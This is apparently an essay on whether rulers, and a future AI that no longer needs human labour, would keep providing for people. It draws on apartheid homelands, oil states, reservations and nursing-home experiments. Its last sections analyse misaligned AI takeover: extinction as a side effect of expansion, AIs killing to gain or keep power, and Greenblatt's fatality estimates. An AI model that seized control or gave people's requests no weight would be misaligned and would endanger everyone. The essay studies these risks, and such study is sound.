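The "intelligence curse", a similar argument from 2025, applies to companies as well as governments. A large firm hires junior analysts partly for the work they do now and partly because some of them will run the firm in 20 years. If an AI agent does the job better for a fraction of the salary, the firm has no reason to hire or train them, and a firm that keeps them out of loyalty will lose business to one that doesn't. The government then has no financial reason to educate the people who would have taken those jobs. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but they cannot pay for them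 without wages, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies gains nothing by paying instead.

Critics have several replies. Oil, the usual comparison, keeps its value while its owner does nothing, whereas an AI company has to keep improving its systems or a competitor will overtake it. That may be true, but it doesn't obviously help anyone who is out of work. A better reply is that AI could make food, medicine and housing much cheaper. In the formula, *w* would rise as *r* fell, so rulers who cared only slightly about people might still look after them. And most rulers do seem to care slightly. In 2020 many governments shut down large parts of their economies, chiefly to protect old people, most of whom had retired. (Old people also vote.)

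Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. They say governments should pass it before losing their incentive to care about citizens. The tax would be collected where customers use a model, so poorer countries that host no AI companies would get a share. It would apply only to final consumers, which might give a government some reason to keep people able to afford AI services. But if most people's income came from the state, the government would only be taxing back part of what it had handed out.

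### South Africa's homelands

The apartheid government, which ruled South Africa from 1948 to 1994, depended on Black workers but did not want them as citizens. According to *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967*, the ruling party held that Africans were in "White" areas only for the work they did, and should have no political rights or permanent right of residence there. The government assigned them to ten "homelands", scattered territories that covered about 13 percent of the country. It planned to turn these into separate states, which would make Black South Africans foreigners in the places where they worked.

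Pass laws enforced the plan. Black people generally needed a permit to stay in a town for more than 72 hours, unless they had been born there or had worked there for many years. The permit usually depended on having a job. In a 1967 circular, the government told officials to resettle people who had become "superfluous in the labour market". The circular listed the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children. It also listed doctors, lawyers and traders whom Black patients and customers presumably needed but the white economy did not.

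Researchers set up the Surplus People Project in 1979 to study the removals. Its standard estimate, which South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission cites, is that 3.5 million people were moved between 1960 and 1982. The government admitted to almost two million, according to South African History Online's *South Africa concedes that almost two million Black people have been relocated* (2012).

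Not all of these people were surplus workers. According to Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*, the Group Areas Act, which divided towns by race, forced more than 860,000 of them to move. Many kept working for white employers but had a longer journey. Others owned farmland in areas the government reserved for white people. Wolfe's two pressures, for labour and for land, both applied here. But the project's largest category, about 1.1 million people, came from white-owned farms, where tractors and harvesters had replaced much of the workforce. *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* describes the relocation sites as rural "dumping grounds" for women, the elderly, the unemployed and people the government considered politically undesirable.

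The people in these places were often the families of workers in the cities. A miner lived in a single-sex hostel on a contract of about a year, and the mine paid him too little to support a family, on the theory that his wife could grow food in the homeland. If he became too ill to work, the mine sent him back to her. The word "surplus" is misleading because the homelands saved employers the cost of raising, nursing and burying their workers, and held a supply of people who would take almost any job.

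Dependence on their labour gave Black workers some power. In 1973 tens of thousands went on strike around Durban, and in 1979 the government legally recognised Black unions. People in the resettlement camps had no work to withhold. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission describes communities dumped in the homelands without jobs, living with "powerlessness, vulnerability, fear and injustice". But even the workers had waited decades for union rights, and the state invested only as much in them as their jobs required. In 1970 it spent less than a tenth as much on a Black pupil as on a white one, because it mostly wanted unskilled labour.

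### Oil money in Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A *rentier state* lives largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, which takes few workers to extract. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to buy off some and repress others. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

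Some political scientists expected a government that does not need its people's work or taxes to keep them quiet with free services, and others expected the rulers to keep the money. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that both have happened. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

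A state that does not need its people's work can neglect them or look after them very well. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Oman had oil money for several years before its people benefited. Its ruler, Sultan Said, distrusted education and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. But by then rebels in the southern region of Dhofar, who resented the country's poverty, had become a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow the monarchy. When a second group began attacks in the north in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

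Qaboos announced plans for schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. He also spent heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976. British diplomats reported that he saw development as essential to his survival, and that civilian services were drawing people in Dhofar away from the rebels.

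To find out whether this was typical, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced serious movements against the government with weighted averages of countries that did not. Oil-rich states improved health and schooling when the movement wanted to take over the central government. After 15 years, their secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. Health and schooling did not consistently improve in states without oil, which had less to spend, or in states where rebels wanted to break away, since better services do little to satisfy people who want their own country. The enrolment result is based on only nine countries. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not clearly for religious or fascist ones.

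These rulers responded to *s* in the formula. Eibl and Hertog expect such spending to last because cutting it would give opponents a cause, and Oman's services lasted for decades after the rebellion. Rulers still spend more when they are frightened. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits and Oman promised 50,000 jobs. A ruler with an automated army might feel much safer and so have less reason to spend.

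### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners. They build the roads, drive the taxis and clean the houses, and the economy would stop within days if they left. It would be affected far less if Qatari citizens stopped working. Yet citizens get free health care and schooling, help with housing, and well-paid government jobs, while many migrants live in crowded dormitories, work in dangerous heat and owe money to the agents who recruited them. Under the traditional sponsorship system, workers needed their employer's consent to change jobs. Qatar abolished that rule in 2020, though workers still report obstacles.

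Qatar treats its citizens better than its migrant workers, even though it needs the migrants' work more. It needs migrants as a group but rarely needs a particular one. If a labourer complains, his employer can replace him with another from Nepal or Bangladesh, and the government can deport him. Citizens have nowhere else to go. They also have relatives in the ministries and the army, and their discontent could threaten the ruling family.

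Even citizens can lose their status. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. It has also long refused nationality, and many of its benefits, to about 100,000 stateless residents.

### Does oil money make rulers less accountable?

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the statistical evidence and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger civil wars. From 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After that, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. The change followed a wave of nationalisations in which governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

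Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them less democratic, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Portugal is weak evidence of oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records that go back to 1800, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income grew.

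Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined that analysis. They argue that oil began to block democracy only after the nationalisations, so averaging over two centuries hides the effect. They also argue that the effect appears in Haber and Menaldo's own data once the model treats the years after 1980 separately. Ross is defending his own earlier work, but Lall reached the same conclusion in 2017 after rerunning the analysis with a better way of handling missing data. By contrast, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

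Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss but varied widely between regions. Smith and Waldner think any political curse from oil is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that some of the smallest of these might have been absorbed by their neighbours if they had not had oil. They note that Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies despite being major oil producers.

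Oil has probably helped some dictators to survive since the 1970s, especially in the Gulf. The evidence that oil undermines established democracies is much weaker, and Ross describes studies with conflicting results. Norway was a democracy with a strong civil service long before it found oil, and it is still a democracy. That is mildly encouraging for countries that already hold free elections when AI takes over their citizens' work, though Norway never stopped taxing its citizens or needing them as workers.

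These studies mostly measure whether people have a say, not whether they live well. *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development* (Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc, 2023) finds that resource-rich countries have higher incomes and less poverty on average, though a country can be less poor than its neighbours while its rulers still keep most of the money. Gulf states provide for their citizens but only partly listen to them, and the citizens' comfort may be one reason they do not demand more. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports part of this. Villagers monitored their officials more closely when the researchers introduced taxation, but not when the money came as a windfall.

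### People who will never work

Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people and on some people who will never work. A pension for an 85-year-old brings back almost nothing in tax. The usual explanation for spending on old people is that they vote, have children who vote, and belong to a group that nearly everyone expects to join.

The United States shows how much votes matter. In 2021 Congress expanded its payments to families with children, including those with no earnings, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent on the measure that counts benefits. Congress let the expansion expire, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. In January 2023 an automatic adjustment for inflation raised retired people's benefits by 8.7 percent. A government interested only in future taxes would have favoured the children. The comparison is a little unfair because Congress designed the expansion to be temporary,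 but it has never designed old-age pensions that way.

South Africa is a better test because the electorate changed within one country. Under apartheid, Black pensioners received far less than white ones. The government equalised the payments in 1993, knowing that Black people would vote the next year. Elected governments then added grants for poor children and, from 2020, a small payment for unemployed adults. More than 25 million people now receive a grant, more than have jobs, and unemployment is above 30 percent. The economy still does not need the labour of millions of people, but the government now supports them. The new constitution and a change of ruling party also contributed, though both came from the same shift in power.

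Relatives can partly make up for the lack of a vote. Many of Willowbrook's residents could not have voted, but their parents sued the state. French asylum patients who got parcels from home were more likely to survive. People with neither votes nor relatives in a country depend almost entirely on its goodwill. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in foreign aid, some of it for strategic reasons.

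### How much need explains

How much rulers need people explains fairly well the spending they expect to get back, such as training for workers, but it is a poor predictor of who lives comfortably. Gulf citizens and European pensioners do well although their states do not need their work or taxes, while Black miners under apartheid did badly although the economy depended on them. Rulers could lose power by neglecting the groups they treat better. Strikes are one way to create that risk, but they only work for people who are hard to replace.

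But all of these governments still needed some people. Pensioners vote in elections that working people pay for and run, and Qaboos could not be sure that his soldiers would win. Kulveit and colleagues could be right that the right to vote ultimately depends on voters being useful, even though individuals keep it after they retire. This is untested, because no country has yet had an electorate in which nobody was useful.

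If *r* and *s* both fell to zero for everyone, people would be in roughly the position of foreign-aid recipients today. They might be materially comfortable, since 0.33 percent of a world economy a hundred times its present size would come to about $4,500 a year for each person now alive. But they would not be secure. In 2025 the United States and several other donors made deep cuts to their aid within months, and the people who relied on it had no vote on the cuts.

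## Does it harm people to be provided for but not consulted?

Most of the populations in the earlier cases were deprived as well as ignored. An AI could instead give everyone food, medicine and housing but ignore their requests. In the earlier formula, *a* would be large and *b* would be zero. Whether this would harm people depends partly on what being ignored does to them and partly on what counts as harm.

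### Bands that had to share a reservation

A custodian that doesn't consult people may make bad decisions for them. When the US government created reservations, it often put several bands of one tribe together, because fewer reservations left more land for settlers and cost less to run. Some of these bands had already shared a government, but others had always governed themselves separately and generally wanted their own reservations. *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (Dippel, 2014) found that reservations that combined separately governed bands are about 30 percent poorer today than other reservations.

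An earlier draft, Dippel (2011), explains the method in detail. It covers 182 reservations and uses incomes from the 2000 census. Dippel counted a reservation as forcibly integrated only if it combined several previously independent bands, which was true of 80. Income per person averaged $8,195 on those and $12,198 on the others. Combining bands that already shared a government seems to have done little harm.

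Tribes differ in many ways that could affect their incomes, so Dippel also compared reservations within the same tribe. The Jicarilla Apache got their own reservation, for example, while three other Apache bands had to share one at Mescalero. The income gap was about as large within tribes as overall.

But bands that won their own reservations may have been better organised, and might have prospered anyway. To account for this, Dippel used nineteenth-century mining rushes. These tribes did not mine, so the ore under their land is little evidence of how well organised they were. But it gave the government a reason to clear the land and force the bands together. When Dippel used only the part of forced integration predicted by mining, the estimated loss of income was similar.

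This method would fail if mining rushes made people poorer in some other way, such as by causing famine. Dippel looked for signs of that in Franz Boas's height measurements, the same records that helped show the effect of losing the bison. More mining may have made children a few millimetres shorter as adults, a difference too small to suggest a disaster that would still be lowering incomes a century later.

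In 1990 the income gap was only about 12 percent. Most of the gap in 2000 opened during the following decade, after the federal government had given reservation governments more control over their money. Dippel argues that rival factions competed for control of councils that ran the courts and the tribe's businesses as well as making its laws, and that this discouraged investment. If so, much of the damage from ignoring the bands' wishes stayed hidden while officials ran everything, and appeared when the bands' descendants had to govern together.

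### Tribal governments after 1975

*American Indian Self-Determination* (Cornell and Kalt, 2010) describes self-rule on reservations before the 1970s as mostly "advising and complaining" about federal officials' decisions. A 1975 law let tribes take over federal programmes and their funding. In the 1990s, household incomes on reservations without casinos grew by 33 percent after inflation, compared with 4 percent for the United States as a whole. Federal spending on Indian affairs had peaked in the mid-1970s, so Cornell and Kalt argue that extra money from Washington can't explain the growth.

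They also describe a study of 75 tribes, in which each skilled forestry job that moved from federal to tribal control raised output by 38,000 board feet of timber, and the timber sold for 4.5 percent more. Among tribes that took over their health programmes with the most freedom to run them, 86 percent of programmes reported shorter waiting times and none reported longer ones.

This evidence is too weak to support Cornell and Kalt's claim that self-determination is the only policy that has worked. Tribes chose whether to take over a programme, and the ones that did were probably better at running things to begin with. Programmes that report their own waiting times have a reason to understate them. The business successes in the paper are individual cases, and the income figures compare only two census years. The forestry study is more convincing, because it allowed for the quality of the logs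 and for legal limits on cutting.

Votes held under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 allow a better comparison. Each tribe could choose whether to organise under the law, which brought federal development programmes and closer federal supervision. In *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, Frye and Parker (2021) found that by 2016 the more autonomous reservations had incomes 12 to 15 percent higher, after allowing for incomes in the 1930s. They also looked separately at tribes where the vote was close, since a few families could have tipped the result either way. The Hoover Institution's summary of this research, *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022), adds that most of the gap opened before 1980, when federal supervision was heaviest.

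Autonomy was also riskier. Incomes varied more among the autonomous reservations, and federal supervision may have protected a few tribes from doing very badly.

These studies mostly measure money. They suggest that ignoring people can make them poor, and a rich enough AI could make up for that. It might also know more about a reservation's soil and timber than any official did, which would prevent some mistakes. But a custodian with a *b* of zero would not consider it a mistake to build a town that nobody wanted.

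### What casino money did

In the opposite comparison, people's income changes but their say in things does not. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing about half of the profits equally among its members. Each member received an average of roughly $5,000 or $6,000 a year. Researchers happened to have been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about 350 of them American Indian, so they already knew how the families had been doing before the payments began.

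*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compared Cherokee children who lived at home for six years of payments with older children who had only two. It used non-Indian neighbours, who received no payments, to control for other changes in the area. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made 16- and 17-year-olds 22 percent less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents did not work less, and they got on better with their children.

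The benefits lasted. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, followed the same people to age 30. After allowing for earlier differences, those whose families had received payments had about a third as many anxiety symptoms and half as many depression symptoms as their neighbours. Their social relationships were no better.

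The tribe spent the rest of the profits on things like health care, housing and schools, which could explain some of this. But the money families received seems to have helped. All the Cherokee children lived under the same tribal government and had the same new services, yet those whose families received more money for longer did better.

But the tribe owned the casino and decided how to share the profits, so the payments were not an allowance from an indifferent custodian. The same cheque might have meant less to people who had no say in that decision and could not stop someone else from cancelling the payments. *Tribal Casinos, Economic Wellbeing, and Intergenerational Mobility*, by Akee, Jones and Simeonova, reports preliminary results from many tribes showing that payments raised adults' incomes while slightly fewer of them had formal jobs. That is some evidence against the fear that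 unearned money ruins people's lives, but these tribes also made their own decisions.

### Plants and film nights

Experiments in homes for old people have tried to change how much say residents have while keeping their food, rooms and care the same. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes the best known. The administrator of a Connecticut nursing home told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and residents on another that the staff were responsible for them. The first group chose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. The second group also got plants and a film, but the nurses watered the plants and the staff picked the night. Three weeks later, the residents who made their own choices were happier, more alert and more active.

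A follow-up in 1977 reported that after 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. That is 15 percent against 30 percent, and the result became famous. The usual test of whether chance could explain such a gap divides it by its standard error:

*z* = (0.295 − 0.149) / √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/47 + 1/44)) ≈ 1.7

where 0.22 is the death rate on both floors together. If the talks had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9 percent of the time. Langer and Rodin had originally reported a much stronger result because of an error in their calculation. Their correction, which McKnight's' *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* quotes, calls the difference "only marginally significant".

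Even 9 percent is too generous, because that calculation requires each resident to have been assigned separately, and the researchers assigned two whole floors. An infection on one floor or an unusually good nurse on the other could have produced the same gap. A plant and a film night also seem unlikely to halve anyone's risk of death. Only about half of the residents answered the question about their own happiness, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*.

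The psychologist Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment, published in 1976, with about 40 people in a retirement home. Students visited some of them for two months. One group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. A second group had the same number of visits and knew when to expect them, but could not choose their timing or length. A third had visits without warning, and a fourth had no visits. The first two groups did better than the others, and about equally well. Knowing when visits would come seems to have helped as much as controlling them, and a custodian could give people a reliable timetable without asking what they wanted.

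In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that after the visits stopped, the two groups that had benefited declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others stayed much the same. With about ten people in each group this could be chance, but it is plausible that losing something pleasant hurts more than never having had it. Schulz's residents had controlled only the visits, which the researchers could end at any time, whereas Langer and Rodin had told residents that they could run their own lives, which remained true after the experiment.

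Larger studies have found smaller effects. In 2018 Clive Ballard and colleagues reported a trial in 69 British nursing homes with 847 residents who had dementia. Some homes trained their staff to plan care around each resident's interests and wishes, and set aside an hour a week for company. Quality of life improved a little and agitation fell, though the trial can't show how much of this came from being listened to and how much from having company.

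The evidence about work is similar. A 2012 analysis of nearly 200,000 European employees, led by Mika Kivimäki, found that people with demanding jobs and little control over them were about 23 percent more likely to develop heart disease. But this may not apply to people kept comfortable by an AI, who would have no demands to meet. Lacking a say probably harms people's health and mood to some extent, at least when they notice it. We don't know how much it harms them when everything else is good and likely to stay that way.

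### Can being ignored harm someone who feels fine?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and their theories differ on whether being provided for but not consulted harms people who are content with it. According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasant experience, so being ignored harms people only if it makes them feel worse.

In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to this view by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. But they may partly prefer the life they know. When Felipe De Brigard told people in a 2010 study they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay.

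According to another theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they never find out that they got it. A ward who wants to live elsewhere is therefore worse off for having to stay, even if cheerful. Many people also want a say for its own sake, so a custodian that correctly guessed and granted all their other wishes without consulting them would still leave that wish unmet.

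A third view is that directing one's own life is part of living well, even if someone else would do it better. John Stuart Mill wrote that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". One objection is that people gladly leave much to others, including their water supply, and no single voter has much control over a country. But most adults can still choose their friends, their work and where to live, within limits, and a custodian could take those choices away too.

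Suppose that Marta wants above all to live in the valley where her family is buried. Failing that, she would like to live by the sea, and a town is her last choice. She could have any of three lives:

| | How it feels | Does she get what she wants? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Very pleasant | No, it is her last choice | The custodian |
| Valley | Fairly pleasant, with hard winters | Yes | The custodian, for reasons of its own |
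| Port | Often miserable | Partly, it is her second choice | Marta and her neighbours, after she loses a close vote |

A hedonist ranks Marta's life in the town first and her life in the port last. If getting what she wants matters most, the valley comes first and the town last. If self-direction matters most, the port is best and the other two lives fall short in the same way. Whether the town is the best thing a custodian could do for Marta or one of the worst therefore depends on which of these views is right.

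This exposes a gap in the formula *G* + *aW* + *bP*, which treats *W*, how well people fare, as separate from *P*, how far they get what they ask for. That makes sense to a hedonist. But if faring well largely means getting what one wants, a custodian that gives weight to *W* must also give weight to most of *P*. An AI could care sincerely about human welfare and still send everyone to the town, if its developers had given it the hedonist theory and Marta held the desire-based one.

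### Wanting less because less is available

A custodian can't settle the matter by asking people whether they are satisfied, because people often stop wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared it to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this change, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately learning to want different things, as someone might do after an injury ends a sporting career.

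The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows in Bengal generally had harder lives than widowers, so they are unlikely to have been so much healthier. Sen concluded that the widows had learned to expect very little.

A simple model shows what this does to a survey. Suppose people report

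satisfaction = *x* − *e*

where *x* is how good their conditions are and *e* is what they have come to expect. Conditions are 4 out of 10, people expect 8, and each year their expectations move halfway toward what they have. Satisfaction starts at −4, then rises to −2, −1 and −0.5 over three years, although nothing has improved. A custodian that wants high scores can raise *x*, which costs something, or wait for *e* to fall. (An AI might also be able to lower people's expectations directly by changing what they want.)

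A hedonist can reply that adaptation makes people better off if it makes them feel better. That is fair if the survey measures how they feel, but it may only measure how they compare their lives with what they expected, and the widows' aches presumably hurt whether or not they mentioned them.

Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way to ignore it. Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and they understandably resent being told that they have just lowered their standards. A custodian that dismisses contentment as adaptation and complaints as ingratitude has stopped learning from the people it looks after. The psychiatrists at St. Elizabeths made much the same mistake when they treated patients' objections as symptoms.

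Researchers can learn more by offering people a real alternative and seeing whether they take it, as they do with hens, or by asking people who have lived both ways. Tribes have lived under both federal management and their own, and Cornell and Kalt write that it would be hard to find one that would choose to go back. Tribal leaders' preference is partly self-interested, since they would lose power by going back. But the 1975 law does let a tribe return a programme to the federal government if running it goes badly.

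## Why would an AI that does not need humans keep them alive?

People can survive under an indifferent custodian only if it keeps feeding them. Laws, conscience and press coverage kept nursing homes and the US government feeding the people who depended on them, at least most of the time. An AI that had taken over and had no use for humans might not be constrained by any of these. A common prediction is that it would kill everyone without specifically intending to.

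### Death as a side effect

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers a completely indifferent AI, for which *a* and *b* in the earlier formula are both zero. More energy would help it with almost any goal. Plants and animals contain a lot of energy, so it would burn them if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It would do this even though the sun offers far more, because it could use both. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of them than to watch them all.

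The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a long comment on the essay, expects damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth to matter much more than a Dyson sphere. Some rough physics shows how fast waste heat could become a problem. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), so an industry that released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun would raise that to roughly

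288 × ∜2 ≈ 342 kelvin

or 69°C, without counting the warming effect of extra water vapour. People now use about one six-thousandth of that much energy. If robots built more robots and power stations, and energy use doubled every year, industry would get there in about 13 years. (This assumes that the power comes from nuclear fuel or from collectors in space, since solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.)

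Being able to trade with an AI would not necessarily keep humans alive. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the theory assumes both parties go on existing. If the sunlight that supports a family of farmers could run computers worth 1,000 units to an AI, and the family can offer goods worth 10, the AI does better by taking the sunlight. Similarly, horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

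### The price of sparing people

The Earth catches very little of the sun's light. If *R* is the planet's radius and *d* its distance from the sun, both in metres, its share is

(*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ / 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares the cost of leaving a gap in the collectors to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who made his money in luxury goods. Arnault will not send you $77. He could easily spend it on something he wanted, but his being rich doesn't make him want to.

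Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to spare humans would let them all die. But he thinks sparing them would take so few of the AI's resources that a very slight motive could be enough.

The main cost is delay. Keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters to an AI with ambitions in space because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Vladimir Nesov, the author of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts the number still within reach at about four billion and expects each few years of delay to lose one of them. Taking "a few" as three, a year's delay costs

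1 / (3 × 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹

of the total, or less than a tenth of a billionth. That fits Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would cost well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources.

### Where a slight motive might come from

An AI might care about people a little because of its training. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. Christiano also argues that minds tend to have messy preferences and could come to care slightly about the civilization that made them in many ways. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they doubt exist.

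Soares doubts that much of this kindness would carry over to an AI. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people happen to work, and that a very different mind would differ in those details. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would have exactly human kindness, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would have any, since natural selection produced some kindness without aiming for it and AI companies are at least trying to produce it.

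The other possible motive is trade with someone more powerful than humans. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would offer something in return for keeping humans alive. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts the other will do the same. Or it might suspect it is inside a simulation run by someone who rewards mercy. Greenblatt hopes an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and in a reply to a reader he attributes about 60 percent of that hope to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own care.

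The evidence that trade would keep humans alive is much weaker. Wild horses have supporters who write to Congress, but nobody has met the aliens an AI might trade with or knows what they would want. They might settle for stored brain scans, which Soares thinks it plausible an AI would sell. Most people who ask him whether AI will kill them hope for a better outcome than being stored as a scan.

### When a slight motive is not enough

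An impatient AI would object to the delay itself. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each month it had to wait, spending a month building shelters would lose it 1 percent of that value, which is ten million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about later rewards and be more willing to make a deal with humans.

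Competition between AIs can also increase how much an AI loses by protecting people. Suppose two AIs are the same size, each doubles every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their sizes. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a sixth of the universe, even though the two together lose almost nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing to stop together, so the danger comes from AIs that can't make or enforce such an agreement.

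An AI that gives some small priority to keeping humans alive might also never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities, even those that need few resources, because arranging anything takes effort. The Blackfeet famine was partly a failure of this kind, since Congress quickly provided money once reformers protested. Greenblatt thinks an AI carrying out a huge industrial project might do better, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

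### How Greenblatt gets to half

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive isn't enough, which leaves

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He raises this slightly because some AIs might care much more and some might not want to expand quickly. He adds that AIs might also kill people to win or keep power, and that a few might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

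| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not caused extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average share of people killed is

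0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

All of this is conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader who liked the reasoning put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, counting all of these reasons. At 15 percent, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep humans alive falls from about 70 percent to 12. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and has since given both a third and 20 percent. Because such estimates change this much on further thought, they are useful mainly for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

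### Alive while the oceans boil

Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include changing people without their consent until they are effectively someone else, and scanning them into a computer if they would object on reflection. But someone who lives out their life in a shelter counts as a survivor. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a slight motive to save people might save nothing around them. It could boil the oceans and destroy the rest of life on Earth while keeping people in shelters.

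The AI could wait until quite late to build the shelters. In Greenblatt's sketch, it expands at full speed until it can build them easily, slows down while it rounds people up, and then finishes expanding. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than this, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. Uploading people, which means scanning their minds and running them as software, might use only a trillionth.

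An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources might therefore leave people their planet, while one willing to give up only a ten-billionth might offer them just a shelter. The US government made a similar choice when it put several bands on one reservation, partly to save money. People in a shelter would presumably ask for the sea back. If *b* were zero, the AI would give that request no weight, however few resources it would take to grant.

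### Does slight care lead to a slight share?

Greenblatt's argument needs an AI that cares very slightly about humans to spend a very slight share of its resources on them. Whether it would depends on the shape of its goal. Let *h* be the share that goes to humans and let *ε* be the weight the AI puts on them, say one billionth. Compare two goals:

(1 − *h*) + *εh* is highest when *h* = 0

log(1 − *h*) + *ε* log *h* is highest when *h* = *ε* / (1 + *ε*), or almost exactly a billionth

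An AI with the first goal values each extra unit of resources the same, however many it already has. It always values a unit spent on its own projects a billion times as much as a unit spent on people, so it spends nothing on people. An AI with the second goal values each extra unit less than the one before, so it gets more of what it values by spending the last billionth of its resources on humans.

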